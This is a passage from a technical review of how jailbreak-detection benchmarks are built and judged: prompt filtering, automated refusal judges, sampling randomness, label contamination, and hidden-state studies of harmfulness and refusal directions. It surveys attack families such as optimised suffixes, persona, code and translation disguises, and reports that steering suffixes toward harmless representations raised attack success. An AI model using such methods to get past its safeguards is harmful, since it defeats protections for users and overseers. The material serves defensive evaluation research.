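| Check by hand 318 prompts with phrases typical of reusable exploits | 95 | 1,543 |
| Label the other 1,320 by hand | 605 | 938 |

The paper gives the final number of prompts as 900, although its counts add up to 938. The prompts removed in the last step included attacks written for one purpose, harmful requests without an exploit, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for users. None of these steps tested whether a prompt worked. The steps narrowed the benchmark to reusable exploits, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well a detector catches attacks written for a single request.

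Of the 938 prompts, 866 had no payload. Piet and colleagues took harmful requests from three existing collections and added a different one to each of the 866 and to each draw from JailbreakChat. Most of the finished prompts are therefore combinations that perhaps nobody had sent to a model before. A popular exploit may fail with its new payload, and some payloads were so mild that a model could answer them harmlessly.

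The results make it possible to estimate how many combinations worked. Piet and colleagues' active monitor, which looks only at prompts that drew a harmful response, detected 95.9 per cent of the attacks with harmful responses and 81.5 per cent of all attacks. Since it cannot detect any of the others, the share with harmful responses must be about

$$\frac{0.815}{0.959} \approx 0.85$$

Roughly 15 per cent of the attacks, or nearly 600 prompts, drew no response from the target model, Mistral, that the moderation tool flagged as harmful. Piet and colleagues examined a sample of these prompts and found that Mistral had refused some, while others had mild payloads or were so long that Mistral had little or no room to respond.

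Piet and colleagues noticed the 54 attacks from WildChat because Mistral's responses to them were toxic. No other attack in JailbreaksOverTime had to produce a toxic response to be included. The JailbreakChat exploits were chosen for their popularity, and human readers selected those from JailbreakHub. A single detection rate for the benchmark combines attacks chosen in all three ways.

### Choosing attack settings that work

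MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a benchmark that tests how well models resist jailbreaks. It scores models rather than detectors, but Maple and colleagues describe choices that a detector benchmark would also involve. They send each harmful request to a model twice, once in plain words and once inside an attack, and compare the shares of unsafe responses.

To select the requests, Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 prompts through 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each of 11 subject areas, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models responded safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then chose 24 for each area, 264 in all, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to disguise.

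Requiring at least two unsafe responses gives some assurance that a request can produce harmful content, but it also removes every request that all 12 models handled safely. Developers may have trained their models hardest to refuse those requests, and an operator may especially want to know whether a jailbreak can get around that training. A detector benchmark built from the 264 requests would not contain the removed requests in any form.

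Many attacks have adjustable settings. To choose among them, Maple and colleagues tried each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept the settings with the highest success rates. They did not use the development prompts in the benchmark. The best of several settings on a small sample owes part of its lead to luck, and testing it on new prompts keeps that luck out of the final result. For a setting that succeeds half the time, the 95 per cent margin of error with 15 prompts is about 25 percentage points for any one model.

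They also removed prompts in which the disguise was invalid or incomplete and replaced them with prompts from another attack of the same general type. Because this step depends on whether a prompt is well formed, not whether it succeeded, a builder who labels by attempt could use it to remove garbled prompts without discarding well-formed attacks that the model refused. However, the replacements shift the mix from attacks that often produce broken prompts toward attacks that seldom do.

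Finally, Maple and colleagues excluded from the test any model that had helped to make the attacks or tune their settings, since prompts optimised against a model are likely to work unusually well on it. The rule failed once. Qwen2.5-7B had helped to generate prompts for one attack and to choose settings, and the researchers noticed only after they had tested it. They kept the results and worked out how much the attack it had helped to generate could have mattered. That attack supplied about one eleventh of the responses. If *R* is the model's unsafe rate under attack, removing the affected responses could lower it by at most

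$$R - \frac{11R-1}{10} = \frac{1-R}{10}$$

With an unsafe rate of 30 per cent, for example, the change would be at most 7 percentage points. Maple and colleagues say this would not have altered Qwen's grade. The calculation does not cover any advantage the attacks gained from settings chosen with Qwen's help.

Most of the attacks failed, even with settings chosen for their effectiveness. The eight models gave unsafe responses to 11.08 per cent of the plain requests and 18.65 per cent of the attacks. If someone tested a detector on these prompts and responses and counted every attempt as an attack, more than four fifths of the positives would be attempts that produced no unsafe response. In JailbreaksOverTime, that share was about 15 per cent. The share of failures can therefore vary widely between collections, though the two figures do not show which attacks are stronger, because the models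 and judges differ.

### Crossing harm with disguise

A benchmark builder can avoid choosing prompts for their past success by deciding in advance which combinations of harmfulness and disguise to include. BELLS, a benchmark from the AI safety centre CeSIA described in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, varies the harmfulness of the request separately from its disguise. It has 990 direct prompts, divided equally among benign, borderline and harmful requests, and more than 5,000 disguised variants. The disguises are fictional stories, rewrites by another language model, and simple changes to the text such as encoding.

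| Request | Asked directly | Asked in a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 330 prompts; their false positive rate makes up half of the score | Not in the score |
| Borderline | 330 prompts; not in the score | Not in the score |
| Harmful | 330 prompts; their detection rate makes up a quarter of the score | Their detection rate makes up a quarter of the score |

BELLS labels each prompt by its underlying request, so it does not need a target model to decide whether the prompt is harmful. There is no mention in the post of removing refused attempts. The rewritten prompts could still be selected for success, because the attack that produces them revises their wording over several rounds.

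Separating the types of disguise revealed failures that a set of forum prompts might have missed. The detector LLM Guard did well on fictional stories and rewritten prompts but caught none of the requests in two simple text encodings. LLM Guard and another detector, Prompt Guard, also caught none of the direct requests in some dangerous subject areas, including malicious software.

Benign requests in a jailbreak template were just as informative. According to the post, some detectors flagged every prompt in such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had learned to recognise the template and ignored the request inside it. That may be acceptable in a detector of exploits, but a detector of harmful requests should not flag the recipe.

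The main BELLS score leaves these prompts out because its makers consider their label ambiguous. That is a reasonable way to avoid a disputed label, but it lets a detector of templates score well. Suppose that a detector flags every disguised prompt and no direct ones. If the false positive rate enters the score as 1 − FPR, the result is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (1-0) = 0.75$$

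A detector that caught 80 per cent of harmful requests in either form, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, would score 0.85. That is only modestly different from the first detector's score, even though the first detector cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A builder who collects benign prompts in disguise can at least publish how often the detector flags them next to the main score.

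### Size and variety

Filters can leave too few attacks for a precise result, as happened with Candogan and colleagues' 40 attacks on GPT-4. A similar gap appears in the data that Zhang and colleagues released and Tehabsim and colleagues reused. One family of attacks, which adds optimised strings of characters to harmful requests, has 42 prompts for Llama-2 and 500 for each of the other three models. Zhang and colleagues' detector caught 18 of the 42, or 42.9 per cent. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of

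$$0.429 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.429 \times 0.571}{42}} \approx 0.429 \pm 0.150$$

The true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 58 per cent. With 500 prompts, the margin of error would be about 4 points instead of 15.

Neither paper confirms that a success filter caused the small number, though it would be an obvious explanation. Zhang and colleagues report dropping boundary benign prompts that the model refused, so they might also have reported a filter for attacks had they used one. Their other experiments also make a simple filter less likely. Variants of the same attack, tuned to avoid particular detectors, succeeded against Llama-2 57 to 81 per cent of the time. At those rates, a full run through AdvBench would have left about 300 to 420 successes. A shorter run or a stricter judge could account for the 42, so the cause remains uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also say they sampled 500 prompts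 for each attack, but in the released data six of the 12 families have fewer than 500 prompts for Llama-2.

Small families can strongly influence an average. Three sets of persuasive prompts in the same data contain 19, 44 and 37 prompts. Together they make up 3 per cent of the attacks on Llama-2, but a quarter of the weight in an average over the 12 families. Tehabsim and colleagues report a family average of 57.0 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' detector, while weighting every prompt equally gives about 51.3 per cent. The family average keeps the large families from dominating, but it gives a set of 19 prompts the same weight as a set of 500.

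A large family may also have less variety than its size suggests. In another family of suffix attacks, all 500 prompts contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the added characters. To check whether this affected the results, Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the same type of attack. They also tested these prompts without the suffix. The detector caught the following shares.

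| Attack prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request with many suffixes | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| 850 requests with suffixes | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| 850 requests without suffixes | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

The suffix mattered much more than the request here, since removing the suffix made a very large difference for the two Llama models and repeating the request made almost none. The researchers had to run the test to learn this, and a detector that relies more on the request might behave differently. They also reused the old suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so some of the 850 attacks may no longer work on the target model.

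JailbreaksOverTime has the opposite pattern, with many payloads and few exploits. Its 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat use only 76 exploits, an average of about 39 prompts each. If a detector recognises an exploit with one payload, it will probably recognise it with others, so the 3,000 results are not independent. Statisticians often describe this with an effective sample size. For *n* prompts in equal groups of *m*, where the results within a group have correlation *ρ*,

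$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the detector always treated prompts with the same exploit alike, *ρ* would be 1 and the 3,000 prompts would provide no more information than 76 independent prompts. For a detection rate of 90 per cent, the margin of error would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 1. If *ρ* were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 150. Popular exploits appear more often than others, which reduces the effective sample size further.

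Piet and colleagues' best detectors caught 99.7 per cent of attacks, with error margins below 0.1 percentage points. They calculated these margins by training each detector ten times with different random seeds, so the margins show how much the result varies with training, but not how much it would vary with a different set of exploits. To estimate that, a researcher could repeatedly resample the exploits, keeping all the prompts that use the same exploit together, and recalculate the detection rate each time.

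## Deciding which attempts were refused

A builder who follows any rule other than attempt labelling has to sort the target model's responses. Human labels are the most trusted, but they are expensive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 responses. At that price, labelling Armstrong and colleagues' 795,000 scrambled prompts would have cost about $1.5 million. Most builders therefore use an automated judge, whose errors carry over into the benchmark's labels.

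### Three kinds of automated judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A program searches each response for these phrases and records a refusal if it finds one and a successful attack if it doesn't. It never compares the response with the harmful request. If the request was for a scam message, a stage play in which a swindler only boasts about his message counts as a success, as does a page about an unrelated subject. A model may also apologise and then write the message anyway, which the program records as a refusal.

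A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled responses, so its verdicts depend on what the labels meant. The HarmBench classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and a response, and labels whether the response is an example of that behaviour. Moderation classifiers detect prohibited content more generally, so they can count a harmful but off-topic response as a successful attack. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about physical assault that drew a response about assault on the internet. Earlier judges would have counted this as a success, although the attacker did not get what they asked for.

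Souly and colleagues introduced a third method, in which a language model follows a written scoring guide. The judge model receives the original harmful request and the response. It decides whether the target model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A program rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

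where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the stage play contains a fraudulent message that the judge rates 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These become 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.625. With a cut-off of 0.5, the attempt would count as a success.

Souly and colleagues ask about refusal separately because a target model must be both willing and able to give a useful harmful answer. The refusal question covers willingness, and the two ratings cover ability. Under the guide, the judge must also ignore irrelevant text. If nothing relevant is left or the response gives no specific help, the judge must record a refusal.

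| Response to the stage-play prompt | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal in standard words | Refusal | Usually a failure | 0 |
| A refusal in unusual words | Success | Usually a failure | 0 |
| Empty compliance | Success | Depends on the training labels | 0, recorded as a refusal |
| Irrelevant text | Success | May pass if the text is harmful in itself | 0, recorded as a refusal |
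| Part of the message | Success | Pass or fail, with no middle verdict | Often between 0 and 1 |
| An apology, then the whole message | Refusal | Usually a success | High, if the judge looks past the apology |

The guide labels empty compliance as refusal, which suits a builder who wants to keep only successes. The label is misleading for a builder who wants to report refused attempts separately, because it includes responses that never declined anything. Liu and colleagues' categories would suit that builder better. They are rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful, so refusals have their own label and empty compliance falls mainly under "irrelevant" or "unhelpful".

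The "incorrect" category also shows a weakness in the scoring guide, which covers whether a response is convincing but not whether it is true. Fluent instructions that would never work could score highly. Liu and colleagues found few failures of this kind, so for most attacks the larger problem is probably vague or irrelevant text.

### How often the judges are wrong

Liu and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests through five attacks to four target models. Five graduate students judged the responses by majority vote, counting an attack as successful only if the response gave detailed and accurate help. The students and some of the automated judges gave these success rates, averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model.

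| Judge | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 11.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.0% |
| StrongREJECT scoring guide | 21.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% |
| Phrase matching | 70.0% |

The size of the error varied greatly between attacks. For an attack that hides requests in computer code, phrase matching gave a success rate of 94 per cent on Vicuna, while the students gave 2 per cent.

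A likely explanation for such gaps, from Souly and colleagues, is that a disguise that gets round a refusal often makes the response worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin would answer harmful requests in any form, differences in the quality of its answers had to come from the disguise. The disguises that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o likewise scored lower on harmless exam questions when the researchers put them in those disguises.

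Phrase matching therefore tends to overcount successes most for the attacks that prevent the most refusals. When Souly and colleagues ranked attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking by phrase matching correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* did much better at ranking target models, but a builder who used such a judge to choose attacks could favor attacks that produce the emptiest responses.

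Two judges can disagree widely about whether a translation attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 harmful requests, for 150 cases per attack. One attack translated each request into four languages for which models have little training data, then translated the responses back into English. It counted as successful if any of the four responses passed. They compared three judges: phrase matching, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT guide.

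| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with the scoring guide | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight under phrase matching and last under the scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated translation as the task. These responses gave the attacker nothing, but phrase matching counted them as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

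The order of the judges from lenient to strict varies by attack, however. For an attack that uses nested fiction, the trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the scoring guide found 56. For persuasive prompts on Vicuna, phrase matching found 46 successes out of 50 and the scoring guide found 50. In at least four of those cases, a response counted as a success under the scoring guide must have contained a refusal phrase. Either Vicuna apologised and then complied, or Qwen3-30B scored the responses too leniently. The second explanation remains possible because Nguyen and colleagues had also used Qwen3-30B to write the persuasive prompts and had not checked its verdicts against human labels.

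Mu tests this more directly by comparing six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, and counts partial answers as successes. JailMeter-Eva, described earlier, counts only complete answers. Its makers had dropped responses containing refusal phrases, so it tests whether a judge can recognise empty compliance but not whether it can recognise a plain refusal.

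A judge's false positive rate here is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successful. *JailMeter* reports a separate test on JailMeter-Eva, and combining the two papers' scores gives a rate for all six judges.

| Judge | Method | Failures wrongly passed | Successes missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each | 3.9% | 8% | Mu |
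| StrongREJECT | Scoring guide | 5.8% | 11% | Mu |
| JailbreakBench | One overall verdict from a language model | 11.7% | 25% | Mu |
| JailMeter | Extracts the relevant parts of the response, then judges them | 1.9% | 5% | JailMeter's makers |
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 21.0% | 15% | JailMeter's makers |
| JailbreakRadar | Three criteria, one of which accepts willingness to help | 90.7% | 1% | JailMeter's makers |

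The two tests used different judge models, so small differences between their results mean little. JailMeter's low rate was also reported by its own makers. JADES had the lowest false positive rate in Mu's test, so JailMeter's was at least 3.9 per cent there. On JailbreakQR, JADES wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attempts as successes, and Mu's other scores imply roughly 8 to 10 per cent for StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

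The choice of judge model can matter as much as the method. Using the StrongREJECT guide, GPT-4o-mini identified 26 per cent of the successful attacks in JailMeter-Eva, while a version of Qwen that does not refuse to read harmful text identified 89 per cent in Mu's test. Other settings also differed, so the judge model may not explain the whole gap. But a builder who uses a published guide with a different judge model cannot assume that the published accuracy still holds.

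*AI Security Leaderboard* compared the joint verdict of three automated judges with human labels on 600 responses from 2026 models. The judges wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. They missed 33 per cent of successes in biology but 11.4 per cent in cyber security, so keeping only the attempts they judged successful would underrepresent biology.

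Which attacks count as successful also depends on the standard for harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that HarmBench had marked harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20 per cent. HarmBench's own standard is whether a response is an example of the harmful behaviour, and it may have applied that standard correctly. But a benchmark of "successful attacks" chosen by HarmBench may contain few responses that would help anyone do harm.

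### Refusals vary from one response to the next

Even a perfect judge can assess only the responses it receives. Chat models usually choose each token with some randomness, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token and tends to repeat the same response. At higher temperatures, it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

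Nguyen and colleagues measured this with undisguised harmful requests. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. A request counted as successful if any of its 100 responses passed. In the main experiment, where the model answered each undisguised request once, none of the three judges had found any successes.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
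|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the scoring guide | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | About 42% |

Many of the responses that passed phrase matching were probably incoherent, since the researchers found some that repeated words from the request without answering it. The manual review is therefore important, although it was informal and relied on one author's judgement. If it is roughly right, the model could give harmful answers, at the same settings, to about 21 of the 50 requests it had seemed to refuse.

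A refusal is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible responses. If responses are independent, a prompt that succeeds one time in ten would look like a refused attempt 90 per cent of the time if the builder collected one response, and 35 per cent of the time if the builder collected ten. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt never works, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level. After 100 failures, that limit falls to about 3 per cent.

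Collecting more responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that it wrongly passes 5.8 per cent of failures, as JADES did on JailbreakQR, and that its errors are independent. If the builder counts an attempt as successful whenever one of ten responses passes, the chance of mislabelling an attempt that never works is

$$1-(1-0.058)^{10} \approx 0.45$$

The same effect could distort the repeated-sampling experiment. With 100 responses per request, a judge that wrongly marked 0.7 per cent of them as successful would produce a success rate of about 50 per cent even if every response had failed. The manual review makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result, but the experiment would be hard to interpret without that review.

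A builder should record the number of responses, the temperature and how many responses passed. An entry such as "2 of 10 at temperature 0.8", unlike the label "refused", lets other researchers apply their own rule for which attempts count as refused. The temperature should match the one the operator will use. A test at temperature zero is easier to repeat, but it may miss harmful answers that real users would sometimes get.

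### How errors contaminate a filtered set

When successes are rare, even a judge with a modest error rate can fill a success-only benchmark with failures.

Suppose a builder collects 1,000 attempts, of which 100 actually succeed. The judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of the successes but mislabels 20 per cent of the failures as successes.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
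|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True failures | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 prompts in the filtered set, 180, or two thirds, are failures mislabelled as successes. A detection rate measured on this set would therefore mostly reflect attempts that the filter was supposed to remove. Only 10 of the 730 discarded prompts, or 1.4 per cent, are successes, so a builder who reports detection rates for the two groups separately can trust the rate for failures more.

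For a judge that catches a share *t* of successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures, the mislabelled share of the filtered set is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{ts+f(1-s)}$$

where *s* is the share of attempts that truly succeed. The next table applies the formula to the judge in the example, to JADES with its rates on JailbreakQR, and to the three-judge combination in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The middle column uses the success rate from Armstrong and colleagues' experiment.

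| Judge | 10% of attempts succeed | 3.4% succeed | 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (*t* = 90%, *f* = 20%) | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| JADES (*t* ≈ 90%, *f* = 5.8%) | 37% | 65% | 86% |
| Three-judge combination (*t* = 76.4%, *f* = 2.3%) | 21% | 46% | 75% |

Contamination is highest for the target models that resist attacks best. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, three quarters of the filtered set would be failed attempts, even with the three-judge combination. These figures assume that the judge's error rates carry over to the new collection. Contamination would probably be lower in a set with many plain refusals and higher in one full of empty compliance.

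Published filters may have this problem. Candogan and colleagues used Llama Guard to select their successful attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard classified 39.4 per cent of responses as successful attacks and the students classified 11.1 per cent that way, so at least 72 per cent of the responses Llama Guard accepted were failures by the students' standard. That figure can't be applied to Candogan and colleagues' test sets, because the attacks, target models and standards differ, but it is large enough to justify having people judge a sample from those sets.

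A second automated judge can reduce contamination. If the builder in the example kept only attempts that two such judges passed, and the judges erred independently, the set would hold 81 successes and 36 failures, so 31 per cent would be mislabelled. Real judges are likely to make errors on some of the same responses, so the improvement would be smaller.

Human checking is more dependable, and an automated judge reduces how much of it is needed. In the example, a person could read only the 270 responses that the judge marked as successes and remove the 180 failures, which takes about a quarter of the work of reading all 1,000. The 10 missed successes would remain among the other 730 responses, but the builder could estimate their number by checking a random sample of that group.

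## Where refused attempts lie in a model's hidden states

Once a builder has sorted refused attempts from successful ones, researchers can check whether the target model represents them differently. This matters most for detectors that read hidden states. If the hidden states of refused attempts closely resemble those of successful attacks, such a detector will struggle to tell the two groups apart. If they closely resemble those of benign prompts, training the detector to flag refused attempts will cause false alarms.

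### How researchers compare groups of prompts

A researcher first chooses a token and a layer. The last token is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on every token before it. The researcher then averages the hidden states of two groups whose labels nobody disputes, such as direct harmful requests and ordinary benign prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and any other hidden state *h* has a position along it:

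$$v = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \qquad \text{position} = \frac{(h-\mu_{\text{harmful}})\cdot v}{v\cdot v}$$

A position of 0 is level with the harmful average, and a position of 1 is level with the harmless average. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with the harmful average at (0, 0) and the harmless average at (3, 4). A stage-play prompt at (3, 1) would have a position of 13/25, or about halfway between the two averages.

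The researcher measures overlap by comparing the positions of all the prompts in two groups. Comparing only the averages isn't enough, because two widely scattered groups can overlap even if their averages are far apart. The researcher can use AUROC for this too. It is 0.5 when the groups overlap completely along the direction, and 0 or 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Many papers show a two-dimensional plot instead. They usually make it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most and keeps the first two. Refused attempts and benign prompts can overlap in such a plot even if they are separate in the full space. Suppose each hidden state had three numbers, with variances of 100, 25 and 1, and the third was always +1 for refused attempts and −1 for benign prompts. A plot of the first two would keep 99 per cent of the variance and could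 show the two groups completely mixed, although the third number separates them perfectly.

Researchers can also mistake a chance separation for a real one. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. A separation is convincing only if it holds for prompts the researcher did not use to find the direction.

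The groups a study compares also matter, because a result about one pair does not settle the others. Overlap between successful attacks and benign prompts makes attacks hard to detect. Overlap between refused attempts and benign prompts bears most directly on how to label the refused attempts. Overlap between refused benign prompts and refused harmful ones concerns over-refusal. Papers often describe all three comparisons as the separation of "harmful" and "harmless" prompts.

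### Failed attempts between two anchors

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, directly compared failed and successful attempts. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts as anchors, choosing sets with similar formats and lengths so that harm would be the main difference. They took the final layer's hidden state at the last input token, found the anchors' first two principal components, and projected the other prompts onto the same plane.

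The other prompts were 100 direct requests from AdvBench and the attack prompts made from them by three methods. One method added optimised suffixes, another evolved whole prompts over many rounds, and the third had a language model rewrite the request. Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if the target model refused or gave an unrelated response, so their failed group includes some empty compliance as well as refused attempts.

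The table below converts the reported distances from each group's centre to each anchor centre into positions on a scale from 0 (the harmful centre) to 100 (the harmless centre).

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 6 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Suffix, failed | 20 | 17 | 45 | 49 |
| Suffix, successful | 50 | 53 | 48 | 52 |
| Evolved prompt, failed | 17 | 35 | 41 | 23 |
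| Evolved prompt, successful | 49 | 51 | 53 | 45 |
| Rewritten request, failed | 59 | 55 | 61 | 57 |
| Rewritten request, successful | 68 | 59 | 64 | 55 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons within one attack and model, the successful group lay closer to the harmless anchors than the failed group did. Rewritten requests on Gemma were the exception. Even the successful groups were only about halfway to the harmless anchors, or somewhat beyond, so successful attacks only partly resembled harmless prompts.

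An attempt's position depended as much on the type of attack as on the outcome. In all four models, failed rewrites lay closer to the harmless anchors than successful suffix attacks did, possibly because a suffix leaves the original request intact, while a rewrite can weaken its harmful meaning. No single cut-off along this line could therefore separate failures from successes across attack types. Some rewrites may have failed because the target model answered a milder question than the attacker intended.

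Lin and colleagues also tested whether moving a prompt along this line helps it succeed. They changed the suffix attack to try to move prompts towards the harmless anchors, and its success rate on Llama-2-13B rose from 26 to 62 per cent. This is better evidence than the plot alone that a prompt's position affects the model's response.

The distances still do not show how much the groups overlap, because they describe only the centres. For Llama-2-7B, the plane also leaves out about half the variation among the anchors. In Gemma, the difference between the two anchor groups accounts for only 8 per cent of the variance in the full space, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the model does not distinguish them well. The low share of variance is not enough to support that conclusion, because in the three-number example above, the difference between the groups accounted for less than 1 per cent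 of the variance and still separated them perfectly.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A chat program wraps each user's message in a template, which adds a few tokens to mark where the message ends and the model's turn begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the one at the last token of the template. They had noticed that the models refused less often without the closing template tokens. On AdvBench requests, refusal rates fell from 96 to 59 per cent for Llama 3, from 100 to 85 per cent for Llama 2 and from 98 to 81 per cent for Qwen2.

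At each token and layer, they computed the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refused and of harmless prompts that it accepted. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score places a prompt with the refused harmful group.

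Prompts on which the model made a mistake are the informative ones, because the model either refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. On average, these prompts fell into these groups.

| Prompt | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | With refused harmful prompts | With accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but refused | With accepted harmless prompts | With refused harmful prompts |

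Hidden states group mainly by whether the prompt is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refuses it at the end of the template. The grouping by harm held across all layers in all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Whether refused benign prompts overlap with refused harmful ones therefore depends on the token position. A detector that uses the hidden state at the end of the template could flag a harmless question only because the model is about to refuse it.

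Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the hidden states directly. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm and asked the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". When they added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions, the model began to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No". Since "No" is itself a kind of refusal, the refusal direction may just make negative replies more likely, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that it carries a surface signal. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

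The comparison between accepted and refused prompts has some weaknesses. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers also took accepted harmful prompts from another dataset, Sorry-Bench. The two groups may therefore differ in subject and wording. The researchers also identified refusals by matching phrases, which counts empty compliance as acceptance. For the end of the instruction, they could use prompts that a model accepted only without the template, so the two columns of the table do not cover exactly the same prompts.

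The refused harmful prompts in this experiment are direct requests, not disguised attempts, so the results do not show where a refused stage-play prompt would lie. The successful attacks offer some guidance. Successful suffix and template attacks generally had low refusal scores, but some kept high harmfulness scores. If a disguise leaves the harmfulness score high when it works, it probably does so when it fails as well, and refused attempts of that type would lie with the attacks. Refused persuasive attempts are harder to place because persuasive rewrites sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero.

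Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard, which flags any prompt with a positive average score across layers. It caught at least 91 per cent of successful suffix attacks on each model, but only 42 to 75 per cent of successful persuasive ones. It passed 79 to 100 per cent of the harmless prompts that the models had refused. The researchers warn that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike those used to compute the averages.

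They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The fine-tuning would therefore have changed many outcome labels but few of Latent Guard's verdicts.

### How the relation changes between layers

The layer a detector reads matters as well as the token. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. A detector that reads the middle layers may therefore be unable to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, while one that reads later layers could measure them separately.

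Chua and colleagues derived both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at the end of the template. Nearly all the harmful prompts were presumably refused and the harmless ones accepted, so comparing the two groups could not by itself separate harmfulness from refusal. The labels "harmfulness" and "refusal" therefore depend on Zhao and colleagues' evidence about what each token represents.

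At layer 27, Chua and colleagues plotted three types of successful attack against the two directions.

| Prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Active | Active |
| Attacks that assign the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Requests rewritten by a language model | Suppressed | Active |
| Requests hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |
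| Benign prompts | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the attacks hidden in code lay close to the benign prompts on both measures. This suggests that whether successful attacks overlap with benign prompts depends on the attack and on the direction.

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but the rewritten requests activated it and still drew harmful responses. A strong refusal signal therefore can't safely replace checking whether the model refused. The plot includes only successful attacks, so it can't show whether refused attempts of the same types would lie in the same regions.

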